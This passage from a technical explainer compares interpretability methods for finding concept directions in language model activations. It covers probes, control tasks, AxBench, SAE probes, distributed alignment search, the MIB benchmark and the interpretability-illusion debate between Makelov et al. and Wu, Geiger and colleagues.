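Limiting a probe to *k* axes has a similar effect, as the F1 scores for this example showed. A sparse probe can therefore score higher in one basis than another, so researchers have used sparse probing to compare ICA with PCA and neurons with transcoder features. De Varda and colleagues provide the same kind of evidence with their finding that readout weights are more concentrated in the native basis. But these tests mostly measure completeness rather than purity.

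### What a probe may find instead

A probe can find information that the network does not use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a network with three hidden units that copies a number *x* from its input to its output. Its hidden values are *h*₁ = *x*, *h*₂ = 0 and *h*₃ = *x*, and its output is 2*h*₂ + *h*₃. A probe on *h*₁ reads *x* perfectly, although *h*₁ has no connection to the output.

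A probe can also learn the task from the labels, using the activations only to tell inputs apart. A linear probe with 4,096 weights can fit any labeling of 4,096 words whose activation vectors are linearly independent, even a meaningless one. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to detect this. To check a probe for parts of speech, for example, a researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random but fixed label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. The network cannot have learned these labels, so any success comes from the probe memorizing them. The gap between accuracy on the real task and on the control task is called selectivity.

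Control tasks help detect memorization, but they don't show whether the network uses what the probe finds or which basis to choose. A ridge probe retrained after any rotation of the activations makes the same predictions on both the real task and the control task, so its selectivity doesn't change.

### Detecting a concept and steering with it

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested separately whether a direction detects a concept and whether adding it to a model's activations makes the model write about that concept. They used two residual stream sites in each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each site, they took 500 concepts from published descriptions of SAE features, and a language model wrote most of the training and test texts. The test included hard negatives, such as texts that use a related word in a different sense.

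They measured detection by AUC, where random guessing scores 0.5. For steering, a language model rated each text from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, fluency and how well it followed the instruction. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a 0 on any one of them makes the whole score 0.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
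| linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| word counts, without activations | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| first principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |

The difference in means is the average activation vector of texts with the concept minus the average of texts without it. It detects concepts about as well as the linear probe but steers better, probably because adding the probe vector also changes other concepts. In the earlier case where the directions of A and B are 60 degrees apart, the axis that measures A without interference from B is 30 degrees from A's own direction. Adding this unit-length probe vector to the activations raises A by 1.15 but also lowers B by 0.58. If A and B are independent,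 the difference in means recovers A's own direction, so adding it doesn't change B. The best direction for reading a concept therefore often differs from the direction in which the network stores it.

The word-count classifier is a control that doesn't use the model's activations. It still scores within 0.03 of the best method, so most of the concepts in these texts are recognizable from vocabulary alone, and high detection scores here are weak evidence about what the model represents.

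SAE features chosen by their descriptions detected concepts poorly, and the descriptions seem to be the main reason. When Wu and colleagues instead used the labeled training texts to pick the best feature for each concept from the same SAEs, the average detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. They acknowledge that automatic descriptions tend to focus on single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. The SAEs for the smaller model were also at a disadvantage because their developers had trained them on its base version, but the test used the instruction-tuned version.

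### Dictionaries as inputs to a probe

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes work better on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features than on raw activations. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as predicting whether a headline appeared on a front page, and worked mainly with Gemma 2 9B. Each SAE probe was a logistic regression, trained with an L1 penalty, that used the 16 or 128 features whose average activations differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with five methods applied to the raw activations, including ordinary logistic regression and a small neural network.

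Kantamneni and colleagues chose a method for each task by its validation score, because choosing by test score would favor methods that did well by chance. They did this once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without them, then compared the test scores of the two selections. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance.

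They expected SAE probes to help more when data were poor, since a small set of meaningful features should be harder to overfit. They tried training sets as small as two examples, as well as very unequal classes, but the SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement on average. The SAE probes also didn't beat logistic regression when up to half of the training labels were random, and they often generalized worse to altered inputs, such as sentences in another language. In a task about whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room", one of the probe's eight features tracked mentions of living rooms and another tracked materials for scientific experiments. Cutting the probe down to the most relevant feature raised its AUC on the altered inputs by 0.024.

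This is good evidence against choosing SAEs to build a classifier when labels are available, but weaker evidence about purity, because the ordinary probes could use every coordinate while the SAE probes could use at most 128 features. A fairer test of the axes would limit every probe to the same number of inputs, whether those are native coordinates, randomly rotated coordinates or dictionary features.

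*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, May 2026) offers partial support for dictionaries. Jørgensen and Hansen matched SAE features in Gemma 2 9B to the tags that users give their posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball", then steered the model with the features from the 50 best matches. On several forums, the features did about as well as the AxBench score for LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small number of added weights, but prompting did better.

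The two studies are not directly comparable. Jørgensen and Hansen used different layers and kept only concepts for which the dictionary had a good feature, whereas AxBench sampled features without checking how well their descriptions fit. Prompting also scored higher with the new concepts, which suggests that they were easier. The selected features steered almost as well when the selection ignored their measured effect on the output, so the features that responded to a concept usually also caused the model to write about it.

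### Learning a rotation from cause and effect

To find axes that the network uses, a researcher can change the activations during training instead of only reading them. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), starts from a hypothesis about how a network solves a task. For two-digit addition, the hypothesis might be that the network stores whether to carry a one. The method has five steps:

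1. Run the network on a base input, such as 17 + 25, and a source input, such as 30 + 47.
2. Multiply both activation vectors by a rotation *Q*.
3. Replace the first *k* rotated coordinates of the base with those of the source, rotate back, and let the network finish.
4. Compare the output with the one the hypothesis predicts. The source carries no one, so the answer to 17 + 25 should change from 42 to 32.
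5. Adjust *Q* by gradient descent to make such matches more likely, and repeat with other pairs.

The final score is the share of new pairs on which the output matches the prediction, called interchange intervention accuracy.

In the two-concept example, we can add A to the base input without removing B by swapping a value along a rotated direction, but not by swapping a native coordinate. Suppose a layer's native coordinates are *u* and *v*. The base contains only B and has the vector (0.71, 0.71), while the source contains only A and has the vector (0.71, −0.71). Replacing the base's *u* with the source's changes nothing, because the values are equal. Replacing *v* gives (0.71, −0.71), which adds A but removes B. Along the direction (0.71, −0.71), the base has the value 0 and the source has 1. Replacing the base's value with the source's gives (1.41, 0), the vector for an input with both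 concepts.

Geiger and colleagues found such a case in a small network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects matched, meaning that the objects were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. DAS found directions that corresponded perfectly to whether the objects in each pair were equal. In a network that judged whether one word implies another, DAS also found a representation that perfectly matched the hypothesis, but it could be split further into representations of each word's identity. A successful swap therefore doesn't guarantee that the hypothesis describes the network's basic units.

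Later versions relax some of the assumptions. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) describes training separate rotations for different values of *k*, the number of swapped coordinates, and keeping the best. In *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), the method learns this number. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains that the rotated space also includes a part for activity that doesn't affect behavior.

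Two properties of DAS limit what it shows about purity. *Q* can compensate for a rotation applied to the activations beforehand, so DAS cannot favor one starting basis over another. When *k* is more than 1, rotating the swapped coordinates among themselves has no effect on the swap, so DAS identifies a subspace that carries a variable, but not individual axes within it.

### The MIB benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared DAS with methods that select from a fixed set of axes, which can be native coordinates, principal components or SAE features. These methods learn a mask that marks which axes to swap. Training adjusts the mask so that the swaps produce the predicted outputs, which is the same supervision DAS uses, but here it serves only to select axes. The benchmark also includes swapping the whole vector as a simple baseline.

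The tasks include multiple-choice questions, two-digit addition and facts about cities, and the models range from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B. All the activations come from the residual stream, except in a task on attention heads in GPT-2. The table gives the percent interchange intervention accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers.

| Variable | DAS | Native coordinates | PCA | SAE | Whole vector |
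|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| position of the right choice, science questions | 74 | 69 | 72 | 55 | 47 |
| position of the right choice, color questions | 77 | 66 | 53 | 58 | 46 |
| carried one | 54 | 47 | 37 | 38 | 35 |
| continent of a city | 75 | 68 | 62 | 64 | 53 |
| country of a city | 58 | 53 | 48 | 50 | 47 |
| language of a city | 63 | 58 | 53 | 55 | 47 |

Across models and variables, DAS had a better average than the native coordinates in 19 of 20 comparisons. The exception was the variable for the carried 1 in Gemma 2 2B, where every method was at chance. That model splits numbers into single digits and may not have such a variable. The native coordinates beat SAE features in all 16 comparisons that included both, and principal components in 17 of 20.

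PCA's results depend on the task. It was close to the native coordinates on the science questions, slightly ahead of them on the position variable, and very poor on the color questions. In Qwen 2.5 0.5B, its average for the answer to the color questions was 22 percent, compared with 46 for the native coordinates and 35 for swapping the whole vector. Mueller and colleagues suspect the cause is the small data set, which had about 100 examples. A hundred activation vectors vary along at most 99 directions, so PCA gives no information about the remaining dimensions. These scores are therefore weak evidence that PCA would do poorly with enough data.

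DAS also has a built-in advantage because a rotation can place any set of native axes among the swapped coordinates, so its options include every mask of the same size. It can also choose arbitrary directions, each of which takes 4,095 numbers to specify in a 4,096-dimensional space, whereas picking a native axis is a single choice from a list of 4,096. Testing on new examples guards against overfitting, but the comparison still favors DAS. Mueller and colleagues therefore treat DAS as an upper benchmark for methods that find axes without supervision.

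The masks are a better test of the axes because they differ only in which axes they can select. With masks, a public SAE was a worse starting point than the layer's own coordinates for these variables. Kantamneni and colleagues mention a similar earlier result for geographic facts. Explanation scores give the opposite ranking, with dictionaries above native axes, but the two rankings use different measures. A mask can select many mixed axes whose unwanted effects cancel, and its score doesn't penalize this.

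The benchmark does not test a mask over randomly rotated coordinates, so native coordinates may have done well only because a mask over any complete basis works well. An SAE, by comparison, does not fully reconstruct each activation vector, and its features are not at right angles to each other. The results also provide little evidence about the MLP neurons that did well in circuits, because none of the activations come from inside an MLP.

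### Swaps that work through an unused direction

DAS can select directions that a network doesn't use, although it was meant to avoid them. In an example from Makelov and colleagues, a three-unit network outputs 2*h*₂ + *h*₃. The base input 1 gives the hidden values (1, 0, 1), and the source input 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Replacing the base's *h*₃ with the source's correctly changes the output from 1 to 5.

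We can now swap along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), halfway between *h*₁ and *h*₂. The values along it are 0.71 for the base and 3.54 for the source. The difference of 2.83, multiplied by the direction, adds (2, 2, 0) to the base and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as when we swap *h*₃. The swap uses the information in *h*₁ to push *h*₂ to a value it never has in normal operation. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. The intervention changes the output as if the network used this direction to store *x*, but it does so by activating a path that is normally dormant.

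They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, using sentences such as "After Ann and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to", where the correct next word is "Ann". Earlier work had found that the model represents which name comes first, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. They used DAS to find a single direction for this order, once in the layer's MLP activations and once in the residual stream after the layer. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of more than 100 percent means that the average preference reversed.

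| Values swapped | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| the same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| all MLP activations | −8% | 0% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| the same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| whole residual stream vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to only 768 coordinates, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations are disconnected, meaning that changes along them cannot affect anything later. Removing the part of the direction that lies in those dimensions eliminates most of its effect. Swapping the MLP's entire activation, which includes that direction, slightly strengthens the right answer. The direction in the residual stream passes both checks, but its disconnected part is only approximate. It is the part that three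 important attention heads do not read, and other parts of the model may still read it.

### The same network after a rotation

Makelov and colleagues rewrite the three-unit toy network in rotated axes, the first of which is the suspicious direction (0.71, 0.71, 0). The hidden values become (0.71*x*, −1.22*x*, 0) and the output weights become (1.41, 0, 1.73). The network still computes *x*, but in this basis the suspicious direction is an ordinary unit that carries *x* to the output. The second unit has no effect and the third is dormant.

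Conversely, the old *h*₃, which looked genuine before, now looks illusory because in the new axes it is a combination of the disconnected unit and the dormant one. Only the axes have changed, not the function or its activations, so in this linear network, whether a direction looks illusory depends on the basis.

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this and say the distinction in the toy network is artificial. They argue that real models offer less freedom, because a comparable rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix MLP activations with the residual stream. Researchers have good reason to keep these separate, since attention heads and MLP layers seem to do different kinds of work. The argument relies on a privileged division of the network into parts, even if it doesn't rely on a privileged basis within each part.

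### The published reply

Several of the researchers behind DAS responded in January 2024 with *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They reject the word "illusion" and regard these directions as discoveries about how networks spread information over many units. They make three main objections.

The test for an illusion can reject a direction that everyone accepts. Removing the disconnected part of *h*₃ in the toy network leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). If we don't rescale this shorter vector, the swap keeps only 20 percent of its effect, and the output is 1.8 instead of 5. The suspicious direction keeps 40 percent, so it looks better than *h*₃. If we rescale what remains to unit length, as an ordinary swap requires, both directions keep their full effect, although according to the reply, rescaling should make the loss larger. The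 test therefore cannot identify the illusion in the toy network, with or without rescaling. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the connected part of the MLP's activation space has hundreds of dimensions instead of one.

The reply also disputes that DAS found anything in GPT-2's MLP. It argues that a swap that flips only 4 percent of answers is a failed search. The DAS researchers report about 85 percent in their own work on the language model Alpaca. The reply adds that a fall in the preference for the right name can look impressive even if the answer never changes. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They answer that several parts of a model usually contribute to the same task, so a part is important if swapping it removes nearly half of the preference, even if that swap alone rarely changes the answer.

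The third objection concerns another experiment by Makelov and colleagues, on stored facts such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. They trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction only has to produce one particular answer, so it need not represent anything general. This criticism is fair, but it doesn't apply to the experiment on names, where the test used new names and a new sentence pattern.

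The two groups largely agree on what happens in GPT-2. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment on names, DAS reached about 70 percent accuracy in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4 percent in the MLP activations. They also conclude that the MLP carries hardly any information about the order of the names. The groups disagree about what to call a direction that can change the output even though the layer seems to play no part in the task.

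Makelov and colleagues considered whether the MLP really contains two useful directions whose effects normally cancel. Their best evidence against this comes from replacing the MLP's weights with random ones of a similar scale during the search. DAS still found a direction in the random activations, and adding the resulting change to the real MLP's output had an even stronger effect than the original swap. An MLP with random weights has learned nothing about names, so a successful swap inside an MLP cannot by itself show that training put the concept there. They recommend running DAS in the residual stream, which all information at a token position must pass through, and checking separately which parts of the model write to the direction and which parts read it.
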